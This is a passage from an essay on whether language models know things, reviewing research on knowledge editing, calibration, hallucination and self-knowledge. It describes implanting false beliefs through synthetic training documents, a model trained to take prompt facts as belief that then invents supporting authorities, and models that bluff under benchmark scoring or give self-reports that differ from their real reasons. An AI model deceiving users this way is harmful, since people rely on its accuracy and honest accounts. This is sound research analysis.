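| True belief (Crispin Sartwell) | The claim is true, and the model believes it and whatever follows from it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief (Robert Nozick) | The claim is true, and the model believes it and can supply a rationale | 34% disagreed, 47% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as basic (Timothy Williamson) | The claim is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
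| Intellectual virtue (Linda Zagzebski) | The claim is true, and the model believes it purely as a result of aiming at truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Correct predictions (J. L. Austin) | The model probably knows the claim in the first sense, and probably also knows the relevant claims that follow from it | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

The attribution to Nozick is odd, since he is better known for requiring that a belief track the truth.

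Sartwell's definition is much more demanding than "true belief" suggests, because he thought that a belief can't be held in isolation from other beliefs. As Fierro and colleagues formalise it, the model must have high confidence in the claim compared with the alternatives, believe everything that follows from it, and believe nothing that implies it is false.

In 2024 they illustrated the definitions with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and the claim that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs. But it also answered that mammals do not lay eggs, and the two answers about eggs imply that platypuses are not mammals. By the first definition, it therefore did not know that platypuses are mammals. When they prompted it to explain step by step, it listed the characteristics of mammals, compared them with the platypus and reached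 the right conclusion, so they counted the belief as justified. It also met the predictive definition of knowledge, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is right about nearly all mammals.

Fierro and colleagues call this a very simple example, but the failure is not very convincing. The model mentioned in its longer explanation that some mammals lay eggs, so its flat "no" may have been a loose generalisation, like saying that birds fly. Plenty of people would say the same, and we would still credit them with knowing that a platypus is a mammal. The requirement to believe *everything* that follows is even harder to accept, because the clerk would not know the new departure time until she had worked out every consequence. The predictive definition requires only relevant consequences, and only with high probability. This is closer to what we expect of her, although most of the philosophers rejected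 the definition. Fierro and colleagues suspect that the word "useful" in the survey put some of them off.

The survey had 105 respondents, of whom about half called themselves philosophers and a little over a third computer scientists. It also included more general questions:

| Question | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Do language models know things now? | 11% yes, 54% no | 34% yes, 31% no |
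| Could they in theory? | 24% yes, 33% no | 55% yes, 21% no |
| Should knowledge be defined differently for humans and non-humans? | 33% differently, 30% the same | 44% differently, 34% the same |

Only 22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists denied that non-human entities can know things, so most of the philosophers' resistance was to language models in particular. Roughly 53 philosophers and 38 computer scientists answered a call on mailing lists in 2024, and their opinions are about the models of that time. Fierro and colleagues left out the requirement about consequences to keep the survey short, so we can't tell how many respondents would have insisted on it.

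### Changing one fact in the weights

Researchers can change a single fact in a model's weights and then check whether related answers change as well. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark for this in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. If an edit moves the footballer Lionel Messi to a different club, the model's answers about his league, and probably about the country he lives in, should change too. The researchers found that the leading editing methods often failed to carry a change through to related facts. In one of Budding's examples, an edited model placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin and then mentioned the Brandenburg Gate, but such consistency was not typical at the time. Papers such as *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) still address the problem.

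Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, asked how deeply a model holds a fact that researchers have implanted. They implanted 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than the one in the platypus test. One was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared three methods:

- They stated the fact in a persuasive prompt, choosing the best of 20 versions.
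- They used AlphaEdit, an editing method that alters the weights associated with particular sentences.
- They trained the model further on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that took the fact for granted. They mixed these with the same number of ordinary web pages.

To see whether the change spread, they gave the model tasks that depended on the fact only indirectly. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate how much a bakery spends on equipment maintenance. The change carried over to these tasks when it was made with the prompt or the documents, but mostly did not when it was made with AlphaEdit, which often implanted one aspect of the fact without producing coherent answers.

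They then tested whether the models would keep the false claim when challenged. In one test, they told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. In another, a second model argued against the claim over four turns of conversation. The prompted model often gave the claim up. The model trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes argued back, except when the claim contradicted basic science or history. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

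Probes gave similar results. Ordinary truth probes classified most of the facts implanted by prompts or documents as true. A stricter probe, which Slocum and colleagues trained to separate implanted falsehoods from real facts, caught most of the implanted falsehoods. In the document-trained model, it missed the most plausible ones, including every invented event dated after the model's original training. A new departure time for a small-town train is this kind of fact.

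These results suggest that the method of updating matters. AlphaEdit is the closest of the three to overwriting a cell in a table, and it produced the least belief-like result. Training on thousands of documents is more like a person's gradual exposure to what everyone around her takes for granted. However, some of what looks like inference could be recall, because Slocum and colleagues based the documents on a long description of a world in which the fact was true, including some of its implications. Recall is a less likely explanation for the most distant effects, such as a false law of gravity changing the model's estimate of how easy it is to find planets around other stars.

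Resistance to argument is also an ambiguous sign. A clerk who has read that the last train leaves at 03:00 should drop the idea when a colleague reminds her that the line closes at 23:00, and doing so does not show that she never believed it. Every claim in the main tests was false, so the models that resisted were the ones that responded worst to good arguments. Their resistance is evidence of belief, but it does not make them better candidates for knowledge.

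### When the page and the weights disagree

With retrieval, the new time is in the model's input, while the weights still favour the old one. A sceptic could ask, as with Otto, whether the model then believes that the train leaves at 22:10 or only that the page gives that time.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to treat any fact in a marked part of its prompt as its own knowledge. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on documents about invented facts, putting each fact before its document, and then tested the model on facts it had not seen. Their "belief rate" is the share of answers that rely on the fact without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training with 100 facts and 0.86 after training with 10,000. When the original model followed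 a false fact, it almost always cited the prompt.

Sutradhar and Roger also looked for words such as "false" and "incorrect" in the model's internal activity while it answered. These words appeared strongly when the original model processed a false fact, but the trained model processed false facts in the marked part of the prompt much as it would true ones. Further training that rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt raised the belief rate again. They warn that this makes the measure harder to trust, because they had trained the model on nearly the thing they were measuring.

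The researchers wanted to test how models behave when they take something false to be true, so it made sense to count a mention of the source as a failure. This works less well as a general test of belief, because a clerk who says "According to the notice, it's 22:10" normally believes that the train leaves at 22:10. The original model's habit of citing its source is also better for a traveller, who can then check the page. In one example, the trained model invented supporting authorities and dismissed the true account as outdated. This kind of training may produce something more like belief while removing the awareness of one's grounds that Sosa and BonJour, in different ways, wanted a knower to have.

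Facts dated after the model's original training ended were the hardest to implant in this way, because the model had no earlier information about the events and tended to credit the prompt. A model that first reads about the 22:10 on the railway's page would probably do the same.

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, tried to detect from a model's internal activity whether an answer came from its weights or its input. They took passages from Wikipedia and tested whether the model could supply a name from each passage unaided. If it could, they removed every mention of the name so that the model had to recall it; otherwise, they left the name in the text. A probe trained on the resulting activity distinguished the two kinds of answer with scores of up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Programs given only the wording of the passages scored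 about 0.65, so the wording provided some information, but far too little to explain the probe's result.

When a model drew on the wrong source, its error rate rose by up to 70%, but drawing on the right source did not guarantee a correct answer. Each training example made only one source available, so the results show that the source leaves a trace inside the model but provide little evidence about which source prevails when the two conflict. Brink and colleagues cite Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found that information from the weights and information from the input follow largely separate paths through the network, with neither simply suppressing the other.

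If that is right, giving the model the new page does not replace the old time. The clerk remembers that 22:40 is the old time, but the model has no record of this unless something in the page or its training marks 22:40 as out of date.

### Stable beliefs and stubborn ones

A model may be equally confident of two claims and yet give one of them up much more easily. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, use the example of a model that gives the same support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. They measure how well a belief P survives alongside the other claims that the model does not reject:

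γ(P) = (number of claims x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of claims x considered)

Here Pr(P | x) is the model's support for P given x. Probing the model's internal activity as it processes the sentence "Given x, P" gives an estimate of this support. The threshold t is the model's support for its least supported belief. Suppose there are 50 other claims about trains that a model does not reject, and its support for the 22:10 time stays above the threshold given 40 of them. Then γ is 0.8. If the ten exceptions include "The timetable is the same as last year", the old time still has some influence on the model.

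Dies and colleagues tested 12 models on three subjects. Beliefs about city locations were the most stable, with a typical γ of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for the medical uses of drugs. Confidence alone explained less than half of the variation. When they repeatedly challenged a model in conversation on beliefs it held with equal confidence, the less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject.

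This supports the view that at least some of what a model holds is not stored as isolated entries, because how it treats one claim depends on others. But the estimates rely on probes, and some features of the test sentences may affect all the models' scores in the same way. High stability is also not always desirable. The clerk should keep to 22:10 when a traveller merely insists on 22:40, but give it up as soon as the railway issues a new notice. How far a belief moves under challenge does not by itself distinguish these cases.

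### Can a new error be caught?

Suppose the railway moves the train again, to 22:05, and nobody updates the page. In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) asks what a system would need to catch such an error. Reynolds accepts for the sake of argument that a model's words can refer to real things, but points out that they could do so even if new facts could not affect the model's answers.

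Reynolds assesses an "arrangement", which is a model together with the documents, tools, sensors, checkers and people active for a particular task. An output is answerable to a fact to the extent that a mismatch between them can affect what the arrangement produces, accepts or withdraws. Answerability can be inherited ("derivative" in Reynolds's term) or live. In the inherited kind, the effects of corrections made before training may survive in the model's weights, such as those railway staff and local newspapers made to what they wrote about trains. The training text must have been corrected against the facts, since a model trained on propaganda inherits corrections that served some other purpose. Live answerability requires a route by which a new mismatch can reach the present answer. The model without retrieval has no such route once training is over, however good its sources were.

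A live route is still not enough for what Reynolds calls corrective control, which has five features. Imagine that a sensor on the platform records when the last train leaves, and software compares this with the time the model gives:

1. Target access: the train's actual departure affects something in the arrangement. The sensor provides this.
2. Detectability: the arrangement can register a mismatch, as the software does when it finds 22:05 in one place and 22:10 in the other.
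3. Independence: the check does not simply repeat the original error. A second copy of the outdated page would be useless.
4. Attribution: the mismatch is specific enough to show what needs changing.
5. Effective uptake: the arrangement can make the correction in time.

If the software sends its alerts to an inbox that nobody opens, the first four features are present but the fifth is missing. All five come in degrees, and Reynolds declines to combine them into a single score.

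Corrective control differs from belief. A database, a platform sensor and a diligent employee could together have excellent corrective control over recorded departure times even if the database believes nothing. Reynolds notes that such an arrangement resembles Clark and Chalmers's extended system but need not be a thinking subject. A clerk who never reads new notices has beliefs about the train but poor control over their accuracy. The proposal therefore does not settle whether an update is a change of belief, but it may help predict whether updates will keep the record accurate as departure times change.

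Its main prediction is that each addition to a model should help with some tasks and not others:

| What developers add | Where it should help most | Where it should help little |
|---|---|---|
| Several attempts at an answer, compared for agreement | Questions that depend on consistency | Facts that none of the attempts could draw on |
| Retrieval | Recent or well-documented facts | Questions that need a fresh observation or experiment |
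| Calculators and code execution | Problems the right tool can compute or test | Cases where the data are stale or the model picks the wrong tool |
| Images and sound | Recognising what is present | Calibrated measurement |
| Ratings from people | How well an answer suits the conversation | Facts that the raters cannot check |
| Feedback from actions, or expert review | Tasks with prompt and competent feedback | Tasks that experts seldom review |

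Reynolds proposes to test this with medical questions, some answerable from published guidelines and others requiring a current measurement from a patient. Retrieval should help mainly with the first set and a measuring tool mainly with the second. If retrieval alone helped equally with both, that would count against the proposal.

A further test concerns whether a checker's errors are independent of the model's. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about trains and gets 100 wrong, and two checkers are each right on about 900 of the same questions. The first checker, built from the same model, is wrong on about 80 of the 100 questions the model missed and 20 others. The second, trained separately, is wrong on about 20 of those 100 and 80 others. The first can catch at most about 20 of the model's mistakes and the second about 80, but the second may also flag about 80 correct answers as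 wrong, compared with 20 for the first. Reynolds would therefore count needless corrections as well as useful ones.

All of this is still a proposal, and so far Reynolds has tried the analysis only on simulated data, to check that it can recover an advantage built into them. A simpler theory also predicts the medical result, since guidelines and measurements are just different kinds of information, and each helps where it is relevant. Reynolds accepts that the five features must predict results better than this theory does on new combinations of tools and tasks, with the predictions fixed in advance. If counting the relevant information available to each arrangement works equally well, there will be little reason to prefer the more complicated account.

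## Can AI systems tell what they do not know?

An independent checker can catch some of a model's errors, but a traveller who asks a chatbot about the last train usually has only the chatbot. She depends on it to sound unsure, or to admit that it doesn't know, when its answer is likely to be wrong. This could involve any of three abilities:

- estimating how likely an answer is to be right;
- detecting that it lacks the information it would need to answer;
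- giving a true report of its own states and reasons.

People can have one of these without the others. Albert, the quiz contestant who thought his correct date was a guess, had the information but misjudged his answer. A clerk may be right to doubt her memory about a ferry and still be wrong about why she doubts it.

### Confidence that matches accuracy

A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For a calibrated weather forecaster, it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain, on about 20% of the days for which she gives 20%, and so on. Suppose three models each answer the same 100 questions about train times and get 66 right:

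| | Stated confidence | Questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 40 | 36 |
| | 50% | 60 | 30 |
| Model B | 66% | 100 | 66 |
| Model C | 95% | 100 | 66 |

Model C is overconfident. Models A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but only A's confidence helps a traveller decide which answers to doubt. Calibration is therefore not enough for a system to recognise its limits, because its confidence must also differ between right and wrong answers. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, an article published in *Nature* in April 2026, gives the more extreme example of a model that gets every answer wrong, always with 0% confidence, and so has no calibration error.

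Saurav Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models could often estimate how likely their own answers were to be correct. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, describe this as some degree of self-knowledge about uncertainty. But in 2025 the same two researchers had found that the probabilities models report for claims break basic rules of probability, such as the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to 1. A model's estimates can therefore be useful on average even if they are inconsistent with one another.

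### Why models make things up

For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a chatbot for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such a plausible falsehood a hallucination. Kalai and his co-authors, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that the first stage of training would produce such errors even if every sentence in the training text were true.

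Their argument compares producing sentences with judging them. Imagine a test in which half the sentences are valid and half are plausible errors, and the task is to tell which are which. Any language model can take this test if we count it as accepting every sentence to which it gives more than a certain probability. The researchers prove that a model that does badly on the test must also produce many errors of its own:

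err ≥ 2 × err_test − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_test is the share of test sentences it misjudges. |V|/|E| is the number of valid sentences divided by the number of plausible errors, and δ measures one kind of miscalibration. Each birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so if "I don't know" also counts as valid, |V|/|E| is about 2/364, or 0.005. The first stage of training tends to make δ small, because a model that gave too much probability to some group of sentences could improve its predictions by giving them less. If δ is small, a model that misjudges 30% of the test sentences will get at least about 59% of its output about birthdays wrong.

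The test is hard when there is no pattern to learn. A model can't work out a person's birthday from her name, or tell from other facts about a small town whether its last train leaves at 22:40 or 22:50. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to invent at least 20% of birthdays at this stage.

The three different dates were a sign that the model did not know the right one. But a user who asks only once sees a single definite date, which looks just like a date the model has learned well.

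### Scoring a guess

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* denies that hallucinations are inevitable, because developers could use later stages of training to teach a model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues, who wrote the paper, think hallucinations persist largely because of how people grade models. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth might give it less credit than a fair answer containing factual errors.

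Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its average score from answering is:

p − (1 − p) × L

If a correct answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, a system with 60% confidence in its answer gains 0.6 points on average by answering when errors carry no penalty. If each error loses 3 points, the average is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, a loss of 0.6. Answering scores better on average than "I don't know" only when the system's confidence, p, is greater than L/(1 + L), where L is the number of points lost per error. This threshold is 75% when an error loses 3 points and 90% when it loses 9. Under the usual grading, which has no penalty for errors, the threshold is zero, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right raises the average score.

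Students respond to the same incentive when they guess in multiple-choice exams or bluff in written ones, which is why some exams deduct marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues suggest that people also learn to admit uncertainty outside school, where inventing a birthday soon leads to embarrassment, whereas models are always taking a test. They didn't give their questions to any students, so the comparison explains why both might bluff but doesn't show whether models are more overconfident than people.

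The *Nature* article tested four leading models of 2025 in February 2026: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The test used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and the models were told how each answer would be scored. They abstained more often when the penalty for errors was higher, but not often enough. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four had negative scores, so they would have done better by never answering. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than three quarters of the answers a model gave were right.

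A newer model, GPT-5.5, had a similar problem. According to the website Live in the Future, the model, which OpenAI released in April 2026, answered 57% of the questions correctly on the AA-Omniscience benchmark, the highest score at the time. But when it didn't know an answer, it confidently gave a wrong one nearly nine times out of ten.

### Asking twice

A simple way to use the variation between answers is to ask the same question twice and give an answer only if the two replies agree. The researchers tried this on the same four models, without telling them about any penalty. The percentages of wrong answers in the table follow from the scores they published:

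| | Asked once: correct | Asked once: wrong | Asked twice: correct | Asked twice: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from the first three models and about a third from Claude, which already declined to answer more often than the others. It also removed some correct answers from every model, so a developer who looks only at the percentage of correct answers would reject it.

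The results suggest that the models' uncertainty contains useful information that a single answer doesn't reveal. But *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a check for agreement can miss errors that a model makes consistently. The old departure time is such an error, because the model without retrieval will probably give 22:40 both times.

### Awareness of limits, or a policy about answering?

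Rewarding a model for abstaining might change only how ready it is to answer. Station clerks who are fined for every wrong answer will likewise say "I don't know" more often, without learning anything new about which trains they are ignorant of. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers could directly control the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination by changing the reward for "I don't know", which sounds like adjusting a policy for when to answer.

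We can test for something more by checking *which* questions the model declines. If it withholds answers at random, the withheld answers should be as good as the ones it gives. The *Nature* article includes figures for two smaller OpenAI models that make a rough check possible. In the first condition, the researchers simply asked the SimpleQA questions. In the second, they told the models that there was no credit for abstaining:

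| | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no instruction | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, no instruction | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini gives more correct answers than the other model and would rank higher on an ordinary leaderboard, although it is wrong almost four times as often. When both models have to guess, their results are nearly the same. They seem to have about the same amount of information and to differ mainly in how readily they answer.

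However, GPT-5-mini declined selectively. When it was free to choose, about 43% of the answers it gave were right. The instruction made it answer a further 61.7% of the questions, but its correct answers rose by only 5.8 percentage points. If its other answers stayed about equally good, only about 9% of the withheld answers would have been right. Something in the model distinguished questions it had a fair chance of getting right from those it had little chance of getting right, and this affected whether it answered.

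So abstention can involve both a policy on when to answer and some information about the model's own limits. Similarly, a student who guesses in one exam and leaves blanks in another may be equally aware of her ignorance in both. GPT-5-mini's behaviour without the instruction shows some of the guidance that Sosa requires for reflective knowledge, though more than half of the answers it chose to give were still wrong.

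Other models may have the information and ignore it, or may lack it. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), researchers asked a panel of models about people, many of them little known. Some models often declined to answer, while others always supplied a confident-looking biography. Their behaviour alone doesn't show which models detected that a name was unfamiliar.

### Features that mark a name as known or unknown

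Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a signal inside two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They collected names of basketball players, films, cities and songs, and tested whether each model could supply facts about them. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

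They then used sparse autoencoders, which are programs that describe a network's activity at a given point as a combination of a few features from a large set. For each feature, they calculated how well it picked out known names:

s = (share of known names on which it is active) − (share of unknown names on which it is active)

A feature that was active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. The researchers reversed the subtraction to find features for unknown names. To find features that worked for every kind of name, they judged each one by its lowest score across the four kinds. The best were in the middle layers of the network. One feature for known names was active on "Michael Jordan" and the film title "12 Angry Men", and one for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The features for unknown names were also active more often on the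 titles of 283 songs released after the models' training.

To find out whether these features affect what a model does, they changed its internal activity while it answered 100 questions about unknown names. They worked with the chat version of Gemma, which Google had trained to decline some questions:

- When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the smaller model declined almost every question. It also declined to answer about a well-known basketball player.
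- When they strengthened the "known" feature, it declined slightly less often. It had refused to give facts about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown, but now it invented some.
- When they altered the weights so that nothing in the network could produce the "unknown" feature, it declined far less often.

The "unknown" feature also reduced the activity of components that normally fetch facts about a name, so it seems to interfere with recall and not just add an apology at the end. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

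Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the version of Gemma that Google had trained only to continue text. The first stage of training therefore seems to have produced a signal for unfamiliar names, which later training connected to declining to answer. If that is right, teaching a model to abstain can partly mean getting it to use information it already has.

One objection is that strengthening a feature shows what it *can* do, not what it normally does. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) raises this question and reports that the signal added in the intervention was roughly twice the size of the activity already there. Almost any change that strong might alter a model's behaviour. Ferrando and colleagues compared their results with those of ten random features, which helps, but *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) calls random directions a coarse control.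 Comparing against them shows that an arbitrary change of this size damages the output, but not that the chosen feature is the only meaningful one with this effect. The experiment on the weights is better evidence because it removed the feature and the model then declined less often.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts* also reports a measure of familiarity that works on names the researchers had not used to build it. Given one known and one unfamiliar name, it ranked the known one as more familiar about 80% of the time, against 50% by chance. Changing this signal changed how often the model refused. The researchers also found a separate signal for refusal in a later layer. Pushing against it lowered the refusal rate from about 73% to 36%, while pushing towards it raised the rate by only 5 to 7 percentage points and had no effect on questions about well-known names. The model therefore had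 one signal related to what it recognised and another related to whether it would answer, much as the distinction between awareness and policy would suggest.

Recognising a name is different from having a particular fact about it. A model may recognise a town's name from many news reports but have no reliable information about its trains. A "known" signal could then make the model more likely to invent a train time. The signal also wouldn't help detect a change to the timetable, because the town would be just as familiar as before. Ferrando and colleagues warn that this awareness may be specific to recalling facts and need not come with other forms of self-knowledge.

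Another test uses questions that have no answer, for example because they mention something that doesn't exist. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) uses UnknownBench, which pairs such questions with answerable ones. A model trained by a method called Recall Rewrite caught more of the unanswerable questions than the other models tested, but it also refused ordinary factual questions most often, which makes the result harder to interpret. Suppose two models each face 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions, and both refuse 95 of the unanswerable ones. If the first also refuses 5 answerable questions and the second refuses 60, the second is much worse at telling the two kinds apart.

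### Reports about oneself

A model that declines the right questions may still give a plausible explanation that has nothing to do with why it declined them.

In October 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic published an experiment that avoids part of this difficulty. He recorded the internal activity associated with a concept, added the same pattern to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. The conversation never mentioned the concept, so the model could not have named it by rereading the text. With the most favourable settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. Guessing would succeed much less often, but a method that fails about 80% of the time is a poor way to monitor a model. The result is also only weak evidence about whether a model can report the ordinary causes of its answers.

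Freedman and Toni studied those causes by comparing a model's stated reasons with its choices. In one set of problems, a model chose between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Neither drug was better in every respect. After choosing, the model named the rating that had mattered most. The researchers ran the same sort of test with public policies and software, using four families of models in two settings each.

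For each model and subject, they used its choices on 400 problems to estimate how much weight it gave to each rating, and then made predictions for 100 new problems. The contribution of a rating is:

contribution = weight × (level for drug A − level for drug B)

A model might give efficacy a weight of 1.5 and durability a weight of 0.5. If drug A is one level better on efficacy, drug B is two levels better on durability, and they are otherwise equal, efficacy contributes 1.5 in favour of A and durability contributes 1 in favour of B. We would predict that the model will choose A and that efficacy will matter most in its choice.

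The predicted choice was right 80.4% of the time, but the rating the model named matched the one identified from its behaviour only 61.0% of the time. The match ranged from 37% for GPT-5-nano on software to 85% for GPT-5-mini on policies. In two further versions of the drug problem, one rating was for something irrelevant, such as the symmetry of the packaging. The models named that rating in fewer than 1 case in 300, so they were not picking reasons at random.

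The 61% figure may understate how well the models report their reasons, because the weights only estimate what caused a choice, and sometimes two ratings mattered almost equally. The stated and estimated reasons differed 42% of the time in the quarter of cases where the ratings' contributions were closest, compared with 11% in the quarter where one rating stood out most.

Freedman and Toni therefore examined 314 cases in which the two reasons disagreed. Removing the rating identified from the model's behaviour changed its choice in 59% of cases, compared with 36% when they removed the rating the model had named. In these cases, the model's past choices were a better guide to its reasons than its own account.

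The researchers conclude that models have "superficial beliefs", meaning that they behave as if guided by fairly regular priorities but can only partly report them. The researchers did not give the problems to people, who might have done no better, since people often make up reasons for their beliefs without noticing, as Kornblith observed. The models were also small or mid-sized, and the problems were artificial. Even so, the results are a reason for caution when a model says it chose 22:10 because the page was official. Changing the page and checking whether the answer changes is a better test of what the model relied on than asking it to explain.

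### Keeping belief apart from fact

To report its own uncertainty, a system has to distinguish between believing something and that thing being true. A clerk who tells a traveller "I thought it was 22:40, but I was wrong" is reporting a past belief and saying it was false. In 2025, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues created a benchmark called KaBLE to test whether language models can distinguish between belief, knowledge and fact.

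In one of its tasks, the user writes "I believe that X" and then asks "Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is always "yes", because the user has just said so. The benchmark contains 500 true and 500 false statements for X. Suzgun and colleagues found that even capable models answered "no" more often when X was false. For example, a traveller who writes that she believes the last train leaves at 22:40 might be told that she does not believe it, because the train now leaves at 22:10.

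In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) repeated this task with 10 models and 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe", the models were 28 percentage points more accurate when the statement was true than when it was false. With "I vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points. With "I seriously doubt", the models were 14 points less accurate about true statements than about false ones. The five largest models did well when users claimed between 0% and 80% confidence in a false statement, but their accuracy fell by 18 to 48 points when users claimed 100% confidence.

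They suspected that the models were answering a different question, namely whether X was true. Many models produce written reasoning before they answer, and in a sample of this reasoning about 43% of the cases mainly checked the facts. When the statement was false, models that did this were right only 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. This could have been a coincidence, since some phrasings might have encouraged both fact-checking and wrong answers. So they added an instruction about checking and measured accuracy on the false statements again:

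| Wording | No instruction | Must check facts | Must not check facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I believe", "I think" and similar | 48% | 37% | 81% |
| "I vaguely remember" | 33% | 25% | 62% |
| "I am 80% confident" | 57% | 36% | 82% |
| "I seriously doubt" | 69% | 61% | 81% |

The improvement in the last column is hard to explain if the models could not represent a false belief at all. Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models have the ability but confuse one task with another. They also reduced the models' attention to X during answering. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy about false beliefs from 59% to 71% and only slightly reduced the model's ability to judge whether X was true, but it had little or no consistent effect in the other nine models.

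This weakens the claim that language models cannot separate belief from fact. The problem remains, because the models were still wrong about a fifth of the time or more after the instruction, and ordinary users don't add such instructions. All ten models had publicly available weights, so leading commercial models may behave differently.

The answer format makes the models look worse in one respect. Users often need fact-checking, but the models could choose only "yes", "no" or "undeterminable", so they could not confirm a belief and correct it in the same answer. A station clerk faced with the same question would say, "Yes, you do, but it leaves at 22:10 now." A model that has learned never to check what users believe would correctly confirm the traveller's belief without telling her the new time, and she would miss her train.

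## Do tests show understanding or only competence?

Suppose the chatbot does tell the traveller the new time, and she asks why the train now leaves earlier. It answers that engineers close the line at 23:00 every night. This is correct, but a model could arrive at the answer in at least three ways:

- It may recall a sentence from its training text, or copy one from a retrieved page.
- It may use a shortcut. Railways often change late trains because of engineering work, so a model that always mentions engineers will often be right.
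- It may grasp the reason, and work out that a train leaving at 22:40 on a 45-minute journey would still be on the line at 23:00.

Only the last of these involves the abilities on Hills's list. The others show functional competence, which means doing a task well, with or without understanding it. Millière and Buckner warn that models can be right for the wrong reasons, because the test questions were in their training text or because some superficial pattern matches the right answers. They add that failure can also mislead, since something unrelated to the ability may have caused it. For example, a clerk who understands the timetable can still give a wrong answer if she mishears the question.

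Research on grammar shows how to tell these possibilities apart. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a model should prefer "are" to "is", but a model that matches the verb to the nearest noun will prefer "is". One method is to test a model on sentences unlike those it was trained on. Millière and Buckner describe models trained only on text in which the subject and verb are adjacent. These models still chose the right verb when many words separated them. Another method is to change a model's internal activity. When researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's activity, it became worse at choosing the verb, so it had been using that information. A third method, which matters more for understanding a subject, is to check whether a model that succeeds at one task also succeeds at others that depend on the same thing.

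### Facts learned in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, used this last method on single facts. They invented celebrities and trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on sentences such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", each in 30 wordings. Asked who composed "Abyssal Melodies", the model gave the right name 96.7% of the time. Asked who Uriah Hawthorne was, it gave the right description only 0.1% of the time. When the training sentences put the name first and the model was then given the description, the right name was no more probable than a random one. This happened even though the training text included other facts in both orders, to teach the model that such sentences can be reversed.

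The likely cause is how these models learn. A sentence of the form "A is B" trains the network to raise P(B | A), the probability of B after A, but not P(A | B).

Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities and their parents. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts per question. It could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name her son. This result is less certain, because OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing personal information, and nobody outside the company knows how often each order of the names appeared in the training text.

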